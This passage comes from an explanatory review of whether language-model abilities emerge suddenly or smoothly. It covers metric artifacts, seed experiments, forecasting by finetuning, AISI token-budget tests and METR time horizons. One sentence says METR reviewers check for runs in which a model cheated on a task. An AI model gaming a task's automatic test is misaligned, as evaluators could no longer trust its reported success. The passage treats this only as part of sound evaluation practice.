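
where *c* and *a* are positive constants. The probability that the model gives to the right token is then

*p*(*N*) = e^(−loss(*N*)),

which also rises smoothly. If an answer has *n* tokens and the metric demands all of them, the score is about *p*(*N*)ⁿ, as for a job with *n* steps. The alternative is edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. That comes to about *n*(1 − *p*(*N*)), which changes in proportion to the error rate.

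Take the sum 23,417 + 41,826 = 65,243. Suppose each digit is one token, and each new generation of models halves the loss per digit.

| Generation | Loss per digit | Accuracy per digit | Correct digits out of five | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 20% | 1.0 | 0.03% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 45% | 2.2 | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.4 | 67% | 3.4 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.2 | 82% | 4.1 | 37% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 90% | 4.5 | 61% |

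The number of correct digits rises most at the start, while the whole-answer score stays near zero for the first two generations and then rises to 61% over the next three. If the developer had skipped generations 3 and 4, the whole-answer score would have gone straight from 1.8% to 61%.

The number of questions also matters. The first generation gets about one sum in 3,000 right, so a test of 100 sums would almost certainly score it at zero, even though it is already about 30 times better than guessing. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute apparent jumps to a combination of a harsh metric, too few questions to measure the small models, and too few large models on the chart.

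Their formula also implies that a longer answer delays the rise in the score without making it steeper on the usual logarithmic chart. Requiring five correct digits instead of one has the same effect on the score as multiplying the loss by five, and it takes a bit more than two further halvings of the loss to offset that. The whole-answer score therefore follows the same curve as single-digit accuracy, a little over two generations later. The rise seems more sudden because some of the models people have tested now fall on the part of the curve near zero.

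### Tests on GPT-3, BIG-Bench and image models

To test the explanation, Schaeffer and colleagues had four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Under exact match, an all-or-nothing metric, scores on answers of four or five digits showed the familiar jump. When the researchers scored the same outputs by edit distance, the scores improved steadily instead. They then generated more questions and found that even the smallest model did better than chance under exact match. Accuracy fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts, although they acknowledged that errors on different tokens aren't independent.

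Four models are too few to establish that a curve is smooth. The largest had 26 times as many parameters as the second largest, so a sharp bend between those two sizes would not show up. But the smaller models were clearly getting parts of the answers right, which the exact-match scores had hidden.

The researchers couldn't query most of the other models with reported emergent abilities, so they used published BIG-Bench results. They measured sharpness by dividing the full range of a set of scores by a typical step between neighbouring models. Scores of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 give a value of 4, while 0, 1, 2, 3 and 100 give a value of 100. Of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics, at most five showed possible emergence. Exact match and multiple-choice grade accounted for more than 92% of the cases in a list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand. Multiple-choice grade gives one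 point if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option and zero otherwise.

The count of metrics is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the 39 are specialised, such as the scores for gender bias, while exact match and multiple-choice grade are standard for questions with one right answer. To know whether jumps are unusually common under those two, we would need to compare their 92% share of the jumps with their share of all tasks.

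Re-scoring the same models is better evidence. Schaeffer and colleagues took tasks on which LaMDA showed a jump under multiple-choice grading and re-scored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. For two options, the Brier score is the squared difference between 1 and the probability the model gives the right one. If that probability rises from 0.40 to 0.45, 0.49 and 0.51 in successive models, the multiple-choice grade is 0, 0, 0 and then 1, but the Brier score falls gradually from 0.36 to 0.30, 0.26 and 0.24 (lower is better).

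The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general form. A model has a hidden continuous score, and the benchmark reports only the probability that this score exceeds the task's threshold. Suppose the average score rises by one unit per generation, and individual results follow a bell curve around it with a standard deviation of one unit. The pass rate then goes from 2% to 16%, 50%, 84% and 98%. With a standard deviation of a quarter of a unit, it goes from almost 0% to 50% in one generation and to almost 100% in the next.

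Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues produced jumps on purpose. They knew of no reports of sudden abilities in image models, so they trained a series of small networks to compress pictures and rebuild them. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted only pictures with an error below a chosen cutoff, the larger networks seemed to acquire the ability to rebuild pictures suddenly. They got similar results with networks that read handwritten characters when they counted a set of characters as correct only if the network read every one correctly. These experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but not that it created any particular jump in a language model.

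Schaeffer and colleagues became more cautious as they revised the paper. In the preprint, they called the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. In the published version, they called it "possibly responsible for some" of them and allowed that others might be genuinely abrupt. Schaeffer made a broader claim in Stanford HAI's *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), where he said of artificial general intelligence that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". The experiments don't support that claim, because they re-scored known tasks after the fact and didn't forecast what an untested model would be able to do.

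### Wei's reply

In the blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei accepted that some jumps become smooth under another metric but thought they still mattered. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but Wei saw little use in giving it partial credit, and any rule for doing so would be arbitrary.

Counting correct digits can be an arbitrary way to score an answer. If the right answer is 65,243, then 65,233 and 15,243 both have four correct digits, although the first is off by 10 and the second by 50,000. If the right answer is 65,000, then 64,999 has only one correct digit, although it is off by 1.

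Wei agreed that a smooth measure would be very valuable if it could predict the exact score, but said he had seen no substantial evidence that one could. The loss curves in the 2022 paper had shown hidden improvement, but not where accuracy would start to rise sharply.

That objection has since lost some of its force, partly because of the forecasts in *Observational Scaling Laws*. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes other successes. The PassUntil method measures very small success rates in small models precisely enough to predict how likely a larger model is to solve a given problem. The DataDecide project trained small models on 25 collections of text. With continuous measures, results on five well-known benchmarks were over 80% predictable using 0.01% of the computing used for the target model. However, DataDecide helps developers choose between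 collections of training text, which is easier than predicting when a new ability will appear.

Wei also pointed out that performance on some tasks still jumps under other metrics. On the phonetic alphabet task, the loss itself has a large kink. On three tasks that require written answers, scores rose sharply at the same model size under every metric BIG-Bench offered, including some that give partial credit.

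The second of these findings is weaker than the first, because partial-credit metrics can also be harsh. BLEU, for example, compares runs of up to four words with a reference answer, so a perfect three-word answer can score zero. Schaeffer and colleagues found in simulations that both BLEU and a related metric, ROUGE-L-Sum, change sharply with small changes in the error rate. The kink in the loss is harder to explain as an effect of the metric, because their own argument relies on loss as the continuous measure.

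### What a smooth curve can hide

A model can change abruptly inside even if one measure of its performance improves smoothly. Suppose a test draws on 1,000 small skills, and models gain each skill all at once but at a different model size. The average score would rise a tenth of a percentage point at a time and look smooth. Some researchers think language models do learn this way, and Schaeffer and colleagues called the idea very interesting.

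But loss and exact match often come from the same questions. If the probability of the right answer to one sum rises gradually, whatever the model uses to work out that sum is probably changing gradually too. This inference is much safer for a single question than for an average over thousands of questions.

Some researchers have found abrupt changes even with continuous measures. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports sharp rises in the probability of the correct token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that metrics explain some reported cases of sudden abilities but not all.

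*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) argues that the debate over sharpness misses what emergence means in other sciences. A fluid, for example, can be described by properties such as pressure without tracking every molecule, and those properties don't have to appear abruptly. On this view, emergence is possible even when scores rise smoothly, and a sudden jump isn't enough to establish it. Researchers would have to find a new and simpler organisation inside the network.

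### Why multiple-choice scores stay hard to predict

Removing a jump doesn't necessarily make the score predictable. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examined five families of models on a dozen multiple-choice benchmarks and measured how closely the result on each question followed the amount of computing used in training.

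On a multiple-choice question, the model first gives a probability to every possible continuation of the text. The tester keeps only the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. Accuracy then depends only on whether the right option has the highest probability.

On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the logarithm of the probability a model originally assigned to the right answer correlated closely with training compute (above 0.75) for about 90% of questions. After the tester discarded every continuation except the listed answers and rescaled the probabilities, this was true of only about 40% of questions. The share was no higher with the Brier score, and it was lower still with accuracy.

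To predict a larger model's score on a multiple-choice benchmark, a forecaster has to predict the probabilities of particular wrong answers as well as the right one. Suppose a model gives the right one of four options a probability of 0.4. If the remaining 0.6 is spread evenly, each wrong option has 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If one wrong option has 0.5, the model answers incorrectly. For a given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by orders of magnitude. These fluctuations don't cancel out over many questions, because moving probability from one wrong option to another matters only when one of them is competing with the right answer.

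Wei and colleagues had found a related pattern on three emergent multiple-choice tasks. As models grew, the right and wrong answers both became more probable, and accuracy rose at the model size where their probabilities diverged.

Using the Brier score removed LaMDA's jumps in the 2023 paper, but in the 2024 paper Brier scores were still hard to predict from compute. Even when a different metric makes a curve smooth, researchers may still be unable to extrapolate it.

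### Effects of scoring and effects in the world

Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a jump can be an effect of scoring, but not that partly correct answers are partly useful in the real world. They wrote in the published paper that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences, and that they knew of no studies on whether people's judgement has thresholds.

For some work, a partly correct result is clearly still useful. An editor who receives a translation with 95% of its sentences right can correct the others, and a translation with 90% right is only slightly less useful. If a benchmark accepts only flawless translations, its scoring may produce a sudden jump even though the editor notices nothing unusual.

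For some tasks, an all-or-nothing metric measures what the user gets. A password with nine of its ten characters right doesn't work, and a program with one syntax error may not run at all. Counting correct characters would suggest steady progress that nobody could use. If the share of fully correct answers rises from 2% to 61%, the change is real for the user, even if accuracy per character rose smoothly.

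Even for the same task, the value of a partly correct answer can depend on how the answer is used. Four correct digits out of five are a good sign to a teacher marking a pupil's sums, but a firm that pays its suppliers automatically will pay the wrong amount if one digit is wrong.

A real jump may still be predictable. A forecaster who had seen only the first two generations in the table above would learn little from the whole-answer scores, 0.03% and 1.8%. But accuracy per digit rose from 20% to 45%, so the loss halved. If it halves again in each of the next three generations, the fifth generation will get 61% of sums entirely right.

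Forecasts like this are sensitive to small errors. If the loss falls by 40% in each later generation instead of 50%, the fifth generation gets slightly fewer digits right (4.2 instead of 4.5) but far fewer whole answers (42% instead of 61%).

The forecaster also needs a measure that changes smoothly. A sum has one correct answer, so researchers can track the probability of every digit. But there are many ways to write a working program or break into a computer network, so researchers have no single correct text whose probability they can track. The re-scoring experiments are therefore less reassuring about long, open-ended jobs than about arithmetic.

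Current benchmarks for agents often use all-or-nothing scoring by design. In *sudo L7* (2026), a test for coding agents, an attempt passes only if it meets every critical requirement. The benchmark also calculates a partial-credit score, but its leaderboard shows the pass rate. *sudo L7* compares a failed requirement to an overstated claim in a colleague's report, which makes a reviewer doubt the rest of the report. In *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a computer science benchmark, a run passes only if every measure holds at once. Some runs fail despite a higher final score than the human reference, and some pass with a score no better than the reference.

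*Bank-World* (2026), a test of agents on banking tasks, reports both full passes and partial credit for the same runs. On tasks with several rounds of conversation, Anthropic's Opus had the most full passes whichever of two AI models did the grading. With partial credit, Opus led under one grader and Google's Gemini led under the other. The gaps were too small to establish a winner under either metric, but reporting both lets a bank decide whether partly finished work is useful to it.

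### Progress above the pass mark

In arithmetic, all-or-nothing scoring hides only progress towards the right answer, because an answer can't be better than correct. On other tasks, a model can keep improving long after it passes. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) found that pass/fail scores hide this later progress in current agents.

One of Dong and colleagues' cases is ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests in which entrants look for the best solution they can find. The ten best models fall into three statistically distinct groups by contest score. Dong and colleagues re-scored the same runs as pass or fail, with the median human contestant as the pass mark. Five models then passed 39 of the 40 contests, and the top ten were statistically tied. Nearly half of all runs had beaten the median human, some by a wide margin, but the new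 score didn't count the size of the margin.

Raising the pass mark doesn't solve the problem. When Dong and colleagues raised it to the level of the contest winner, they could again separate some of the newest models, but 89% of the models released by the end of 2025 scored zero on every contest. On a chart of those scores, the few models that passed anything would seem to have gained an ability that the rest lacked, although the underlying contest scores show differences between models at every level.

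The researchers also re-ran 13 tasks from Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line work. The test for each of these tasks measures a quantity, such as running time, but records only whether it meets a threshold. Three leading models tied on the number of passes. When the task was to speed up a financial calculation, all their runs passed, but Claude Opus 5 typically made the program 10.9 times faster and the other two only 1.3 times. Only Claude Opus 5 would suit a user who needs a fivefold speed-up, and the pass rates don't show this.

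Graded scores help only on tasks where results vary by degree. In Terminal-Bench, 18 of the 89 tasks compare a quantity with a threshold. Dong and colleagues found no such tasks in a sample of 30 from SWE-bench Verified, which scores solutions by whether they pass the tests. Neighbouring agents near the top of that benchmark typically score 0.2 to 0.4 points apart, while stricter tests reject 17.7% of the median agent's accepted solutions. For benchmarks like this, Dong and colleagues recommend better tests, more tasks and reporting groups of tied agents instead of ranks.

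## Controlled experiments on training and on computing budgets

Re-scoring old results can show how a metric shapes a curve, but the models being compared usually differ in size, training text and design all at once. In a controlled experiment, researchers change one thing, keep the rest fixed and watch whether an ability appears gradually or suddenly. They have varied the amount of training, the random numbers that training starts from, and the compute budget of a finished model.

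### Abilities that appear below a certain loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. The models had between 300 million and 32 billion parameters and were trained on different amounts of the text. The researchers tested them on 12 sets of tasks and plotted the scores against loss instead of size. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, even when one was small and trained for longer than the other.

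On eight of the 12 sets, including trivia and reading comprehension, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed near the level of guessing until loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. These four were MMLU, a collection of Chinese exam questions, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of math word problems. At a loss of 2.2, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 11%.

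An all-or-nothing metric could have hidden earlier progress, so Du and colleagues re-scored the two exam collections with continuous metrics. The probability of the right option stayed flat until the models reached the same loss threshold, then rose. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors over all four options, improved earlier, but not because the models were getting better at choosing the right answer. A model that always puts all its probability on option A scores 1.5 on average, and one that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75 (lower is better), so a model can improve this much without learning anything about the questions. The models got below 0.75 only after their loss passed the threshold.

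Du and colleagues make the same objection to Schaeffer and colleagues' re-scoring of LaMDA with the Brier score, which removed the jumps. In the earlier example of a two-option question, the score fell smoothly from 0.36 to 0.24 over four models. But giving each option a 50% chance scores 0.25, so only the last model did better than guessing. Du and colleagues believe the same happened in the real data, where only the largest model seems to have beaten guessing. Their reading depends on an assumption about how Schaeffer and colleagues scaled the scores.

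In the experiment, scores on the four hard sets started improving suddenly when loss fell below 2.2, then climbed gradually. A group of 28 smaller models, trained on up to 500 billion tokens each, stayed near guessing on all four hard sets while improving on the other eight. A forecaster who had only those models would have seen no sign in the scores that performance on the hard sets was about to improve.

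The evidence for the threshold comes from only three training runs, of models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, because only those got past it. The figure of 2.2 applies only to this mixture of text and this tokenizer, so another developer could not use it. Du and colleagues add that nothing guarantees further thresholds at lower losses.

### Training the same model many times

A number called the seed determines a model's random starting weights and the random order of its training text. Developers usually train only one large model at each size, so they don't find out what a different seed would have produced. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues at Harvard (2025) repeated the same training hundreds of times with different seeds, using models small enough to make this practical.

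In one experiment, researchers trained 200 models at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. None of the smallest models could do the longer sums. At larger sizes, the models split into two groups, one that did well and one that mostly failed. The share of successful models grew gradually with size, and so did their average accuracy. But the most common result changed abruptly from failure to success.

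A developer who trains one model per size can see a sudden jump in ability even when the chance of producing it has risen only gradually. Suppose the chance that a training run produces some ability is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five successive sizes. The ability will first appear at the second size in 27% of cases, at the third in 32% and at the fourth in 22%. Three developers using identical methods could therefore report three different thresholds, and one of them might find that the ability disappears again in the next model.

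To check whether the metric caused the split, Zhao and colleagues also used a continuous metric, the loss on the worst-predicted token in each answer, and the runs still fell into two groups. Successful runs did appear abruptly, however, when the network reached three layers or two attention heads per layer. They formed a separate group rather than a gradual improvement on the failures. (An attention head controls which earlier tokens influence the next prediction.) This minimum size was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

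The researchers then tested Qwen2.5, a family of Alibaba language models, using the versions with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Training dozens of these from scratch would have cost too much, so they reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values and trained the models further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions, with 80 different resets for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the smaller models scored near zero. At 10%, some scored near zero and the rest scored 25% or better. When the share of MMLU questions was above 20%, all of the smaller models scored around the guessing level or higher. All of the larger models already did so with the 10% mixture.

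The models near zero failed to give a valid multiple-choice answer, which means much of the split comes from the test's format rather than from differences in knowledge. The experiment also reset only two parts of a trained model, a much smaller change than training a new one. Learning the format might also explain part of the bend that Du and colleagues found on MMLU, but scores on their reading comprehension test, which used a similar multiple-choice format, rose from the start. They think the difference comes from the difficulty of the tests.

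A third experiment trained small networks to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted two rules equally well. The correct rule for English moves the main auxiliary verb, so "The dog that can bark will run" becomes "Will the dog that can bark run?" A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary and gives "Can the dog that bark will run?" On sentences that distinguish the rules, networks with three layers scored around 70%. With six layers, most runs scored 100%, but some scored zero.

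*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* found that chance played a similar role in ordinary language models trained from scratch. The researchers used Pythia, a public family of models whose developers saved copies throughout training, and examined five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. In one test, a model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned to do this, but some of the smaller ones never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied a lot between seeds. The probability a model gave to the right number stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next.

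The researchers traced the jump to attention. Transferring the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the copy just after the jump to the copy just before it recovered most of the missing performance. In an artificial task with a known correct attention pattern, giving the network that pattern made learning smooth and almost immediate. Finding the pattern was therefore the part of training that was slow and depended on chance. The main analysis used a single prompt for each Pythia test, although the researchers say the findings also hold for larger sets.

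Luck does not affect every ability this much. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites research finding that abilities generally emerged at similar stages across training runs, although some runs differed substantially. The three models that crossed Du and colleagues' threshold also followed the same curve. In the addition experiment, luck mattered most at intermediate sizes, where success was possible but not yet common. If that pattern holds more widely, the random seed should make little difference to a frontier model's easier abilities but could affect whether it has the hardest ones.

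### Sudden learning under a smooth loss curve

In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) looked for sudden changes that don't show up in the overall loss. They trained a network with 9 million parameters to add two three-digit numbers and measured its loss on 1,250 sums every 20 training steps. Each step changes millions of weights at once, and the researchers split this combined change into separate directions, just as a walk north-east can be split into a distance north and a distance east. They estimated how much each direction contributed to the change in loss on each digit, then grouped the digits whose loss had changed in similar ways along the same direction.

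Grouping by ordinary loss mostly sorted the digits by their position in the answer and did not isolate carrying, the skill of taking a 1 over from the previous column. Only about half of the digits in the group with the highest share of carries involved one. When the researchers grouped by direction instead, the best group consisted of 97% carries. More than a third of the groups formed by direction improved suddenly after step 1,000, when the average loss had already flattened out, while none of the groups formed by ordinary loss did. In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, grouping by direction found groups that matched grammatical constructions.

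These hidden breakthroughs are weaker evidence of sudden abilities than they may seem. Along one direction, the loss on carries falls sharply, but the total loss on the same digits falls much more smoothly, so someone who tested the network on carries throughout training might not have noticed anything unusual. The findings of Kangaslahti and colleagues are evidence about how networks learn, and even a smooth curve for a single skill may combine several sudden changes. Their method needs very frequent measurements, which may be too expensive for large models, and they consider how best to choose the directions an open question.

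Other experiments found sudden changes in the text-processing ability itself. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) studied the language model BERT. In a version trained with modified attention, phrase-level performance went through clear transitions while loss on unseen text fell smoothly.

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a network with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare letter by letter. At one point in training, its output changed from fragments to coherent words, but this change was not visible in the loss. They describe their measures, which include average word length and vocabulary statistics, as continuous. But one wrong letter makes a word incorrect, so a count of correct words is an all-or-nothing metric for this model, and smooth progress in spelling could produce the same transition. The experiment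 also covered only one small model.

Behaviour can also change suddenly while the network changes gradually. In grokking, a small network memorises its training examples, fails on new ones for a long time and then quickly learns to solve them. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers who analysed networks trained on clock arithmetic (where 9 + 5 = 2) found that the part that solves new problems had been growing throughout the flat period. The scores jumped when it took over from the memorised answers. Someone monitoring the inside of the network could in principle have detected the ability before the scores rose, but in nearly all such demonstrations, researchers first worked out the finished mechanism and then looked for traces of it in copies saved earlier in training.

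### From toy models to frontier models

The experiments on seeds show that an ability does not have to improve smoothly whenever the average loss does, and that a continuous metric does not always turn a jump into a gradual rise. One clear counterexample is enough to refute a general rule, even if it comes from a tiny network.

The experiments can't show how often frontier models gain abilities suddenly, or whether those abilities are important. The largest model in the experiments on seeds had 1.5 billion parameters, and the networks trained on sums or grammar were even smaller. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that nobody has shown that the quantitative results on grokking carry over to large-scale training. The minimum sizes don't help answer these questions either, since every frontier model has far more than three layers.

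Large models may show fewer jumps. A network trained only on addition fails completely if it misses the one pattern it needs, whereas a model trained on much of the internet may have several ways to reach an answer. Developers can also correct training runs that fail by chance. In the Qwen2.5 experiment, more examples of the task brought every run up to the level of the successful ones. But long jobs may make jumps more likely, because a model with nine of the ten skills a job needs may fail every time until it learns the tenth.

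A jump during training can also be too fast to matter. In the Pythia models, the sudden rise took place within 1,000 of 143,000 training steps. The same share of a 90-day training run would be about 15 hours, and the jump would be over before any customer used the model.

### Forecasting an ability before it appears

A threshold is less dangerous if someone can predict it. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to predict thresholds using only models that still score near the level of guessing. They fine-tuned the models, which means training them further on examples of one task. Fine-tuned models started to improve on the task at a higher loss, when they were still weaker in general. With more examples, the improvement started at an even higher loss.

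The researchers describe the score as flat until the loss *L* falls to some level *E*, and as a straight rise after that:

score = *A* × max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *B*,

where *B* is the starting score and *A* is the steepness of the rise. The threshold *E* depends on the number of fine-tuning examples *D*:

*E*(*D*) = *k* × (log *D*)^*α* + *C*.

Researchers fine-tune weak models on different numbers of examples, fit the constants *k*, *α* and *C*, and extend the curve down to the few examples a user might include in a prompt. They use the extended curve to forecast the loss at which a model without fine-tuning will begin to improve.

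Snell and colleagues tested this on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models. They fitted the curve to versions of the 3-billion-parameter model saved at different points in training, then checked the forecast against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. On all four tasks, the forecast was within 0.1 of the true loss, and many of the errors were much smaller. A margin of 0.1 is generous, since they estimate that in another family, LLaMA 2, a difference of 0.15 separates a model with 70 billion parameters from one with 325 billion.

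To find out how far ahead the method works, the researchers removed the strongest of the small models and repeated the forecast. On MMLU, it still succeeded when the first model with the ability had used 4.3 times as much training compute as the best model in the fit. The factor was 3.9 on GSM8K, 2.3 on CoLA, which asks whether sentences are grammatical, and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning. If a developer increases its training compute fourfold each year, these factors correspond to forecasting about six months to a year ahead. On GSM8K, one forecast in the middle of the successful range failed, which the researchers attribute to noise.

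The larger models in this test already existed, and the researchers compared several versions of their formula on the same four tasks, so a forecast for a new task could be less accurate. They made one for APPS, a set of difficult programming problems of which the LLaMA 2 models solved at most 0.16%. They predicted that the ability would most likely appear at around 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but no LLaMA 2 model of that size existed to test the prediction.

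The method needs a set of examples to train on, and it forecasts when improvement will begin but not how quickly a model will become useful afterwards. Snell and colleagues suspect that it may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills. A score is much easier to extrapolate once it has risen above the level of guessing, and they contrast their fourfold range with the thousandfold range OpenAI reported for abilities that had already begun to improve.

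### The same model with a larger budget

A model can also go from failure to success without further training if people let it work for longer. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this effect in *More compute, more capability* in July 2026. It tested agents at computing budgets from low to high, on tasks in cybersecurity, software, mathematics, academic subjects and health care.

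An agent can spend extra tokens on one long attempt, which gives it time to explore, test its work and fix mistakes. Suppose an agent needs 30 million tokens to break into a test network. It fails every time with a limit of 10 million tokens, but can finish with a limit of 50 million. The agent can also spend the extra tokens on several short attempts, which helps when the agent or its user can recognise a success.

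The 30-million-token exercise resembles one of AISI's own tests, a simulated network attack called "The Last Ones", which would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Among AISI's shorter cybersecurity tasks, about 8% were solvable only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. On software benchmarks, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%.

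As the budget grows, a model may therefore go from failing to succeeding quite abruptly on any one task, while its average over many tasks rises smoothly because each task needs a different amount. For 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run with the time a skilled person would need. The number of tokens grew roughly in proportion to human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1. By that rule, a 40-hour task needs between 13 and 40 times as many tokens as a one-hour task, though individual tasks vary widely.

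A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first, which affects newer models most. Suppose an agent needs a million tokens for each hour a task would take a human. An older agent fails at tasks longer than two hours, however many tokens it has, while a newer one can handle tasks of up to 14 hours. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the older agent can complete two-hour tasks and the newer one two-and-a-half-hour tasks, so the test shows almost no progress. With a limit of 50 million, the newer agent can complete tasks seven times as long as the older one can.

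AISI measured the 80% time horizon of the best current models on cybersecurity tasks as roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. That increase is 2.8 doublings, which would take about 13 months at the rate AISI had previously measured with the smaller budget, one doubling every 4.7 months.

The token budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the doubling time were 4.7 months at the smaller budget, it would be about 2.9 months at the larger one. A smooth trend measured at a fixed budget can therefore understate both how capable models are and how fast they are improving.

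More tokens don't help on every task. On HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI found the largest gains where an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying out an attack. It tested the link between human time and tokens only in software and cybersecurity. Newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the collection. The low-budget figures may slightly understate what the models can do, because an agent told that its limit is tight could use its tokens more efficiently than one whose run the tester simply cuts short.

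The model already had the ability that a larger computing budget reveals, so the change is sudden only for the person who raises the limit. Anyone who controls the weights, including a thief, can raise it. For everyone else, when the ability appears may depend on price. At $5 per million tokens, a run of 50 million tokens costs $250. If the price falls by 90%, the same run costs $25, and many users who could not justify it before will try it, even though the model has not improved.

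### Gains beyond the budgets used in training

Developers train recent models to reason at length, using a certain amount of computing per task. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, focuses on whether a model keeps improving when users exceed that amount. For example, if a developer trains a model with at most 100,000 tokens of reasoning per task, the model might improve with longer reasoning up to that limit but gain nothing more from a million tokens, or it might continue to benefit from a million tokens or even a billion. Tillman calls the second case "compute extrapolation".

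He thinks OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, two early reasoning models, belonged to the limited kind. In his view, AI companies began to master compute extrapolation only in the year before November 2026, perhaps only in some fields. AISI's finding that newer models gain more from large budgets fits this account but doesn't confirm it, because the companies may also have trained those models with larger budgets, and outsiders don't know how much computing the training tasks used.

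Tillman measures from a level *N*, chosen so that tasks using no more than *N* account for 99% of the training compute. He doesn't measure from the maximum because a single enormous training task would make it misleading, since a model learns little from one example. He describes a model by its ceiling and its slope. The ceiling is the multiple of *N* at which performance stops rising. The slope is the ratio of the gains beyond *N* to the gains that the earlier curve predicts. If the curve predicts a rise from 40% to 60% between *N* and ten times *N*, and the model reaches 50%, the slope is one half.

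The distinction affects how much a safety test can rule out. If a model stops improving at *N*, its developer can test it at that budget and see the most it will do by reasoning for longer. If its ceiling is 1,000 times *N*, a test at *N* gives only a lower bound, and a test near the ceiling may cost too much to run on many tasks. Tillman expects both the ceiling and the slope to rise as developers get better at managing long records of work and coordinating many agents. Two models could then have the same score at the usual test budget and very different scores at a hundred times that budget.

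## Trends across many models: task length against success rate

Experiments on a few models can show that an ability may appear suddenly, but not how often this happens across successive model releases. Two research groups have tested dozens of models on tasks of different lengths and reached different conclusions. METR finds that success rates fall steeply as tasks get longer, so new models soon succeed at lengths where older ones failed. Researchers at MIT FutureTech find that length matters little and that success rates rise slowly with newer models on short and long tasks alike.

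### How METR times a task

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon. At the time, models still couldn't reliably do the work of a remote executive assistant. METR attributed this to agents having more trouble stringing many actions together than with any single step. The time human experts needed for a task strongly predicted whether a model could do it. The 50% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

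To time a task, METR pays professionals to do it as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which limits the influence of one very slow person. If three people need 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the task counts as 60 minutes long. METR has no usable human times for 29% of the tasks, according to Nguyen and Fithian, and relies on an expert's estimate for those. The people it times are skilled but new to the task, so METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors. Someone who already knew the project would often be faster.

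Each model then tries every task six times, and an automatic test scores each attempt. Reviewers also look for runs in which the model cheated. A long task has to be one connected piece of work. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. A typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix exposes a new bug.

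A 50% success rate at a given task length is usually an average over tasks with very different success rates. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Someone with one particular job of that length would therefore probably have found that GPT-5 either always succeeded or always failed.

### From seven months per doubling to less than four

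In January 2026, METR enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. People had completed and timed only five of those 31. The estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed at about seven months, but the estimate fell from 165 to 131 days for models released since 2023, and from 109 to 89 days for those released since 2024.

Part of that change came from the tasks. On the new collection, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Lowering the early points and raising the late ones makes the trend steeper, even though the models are the same. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

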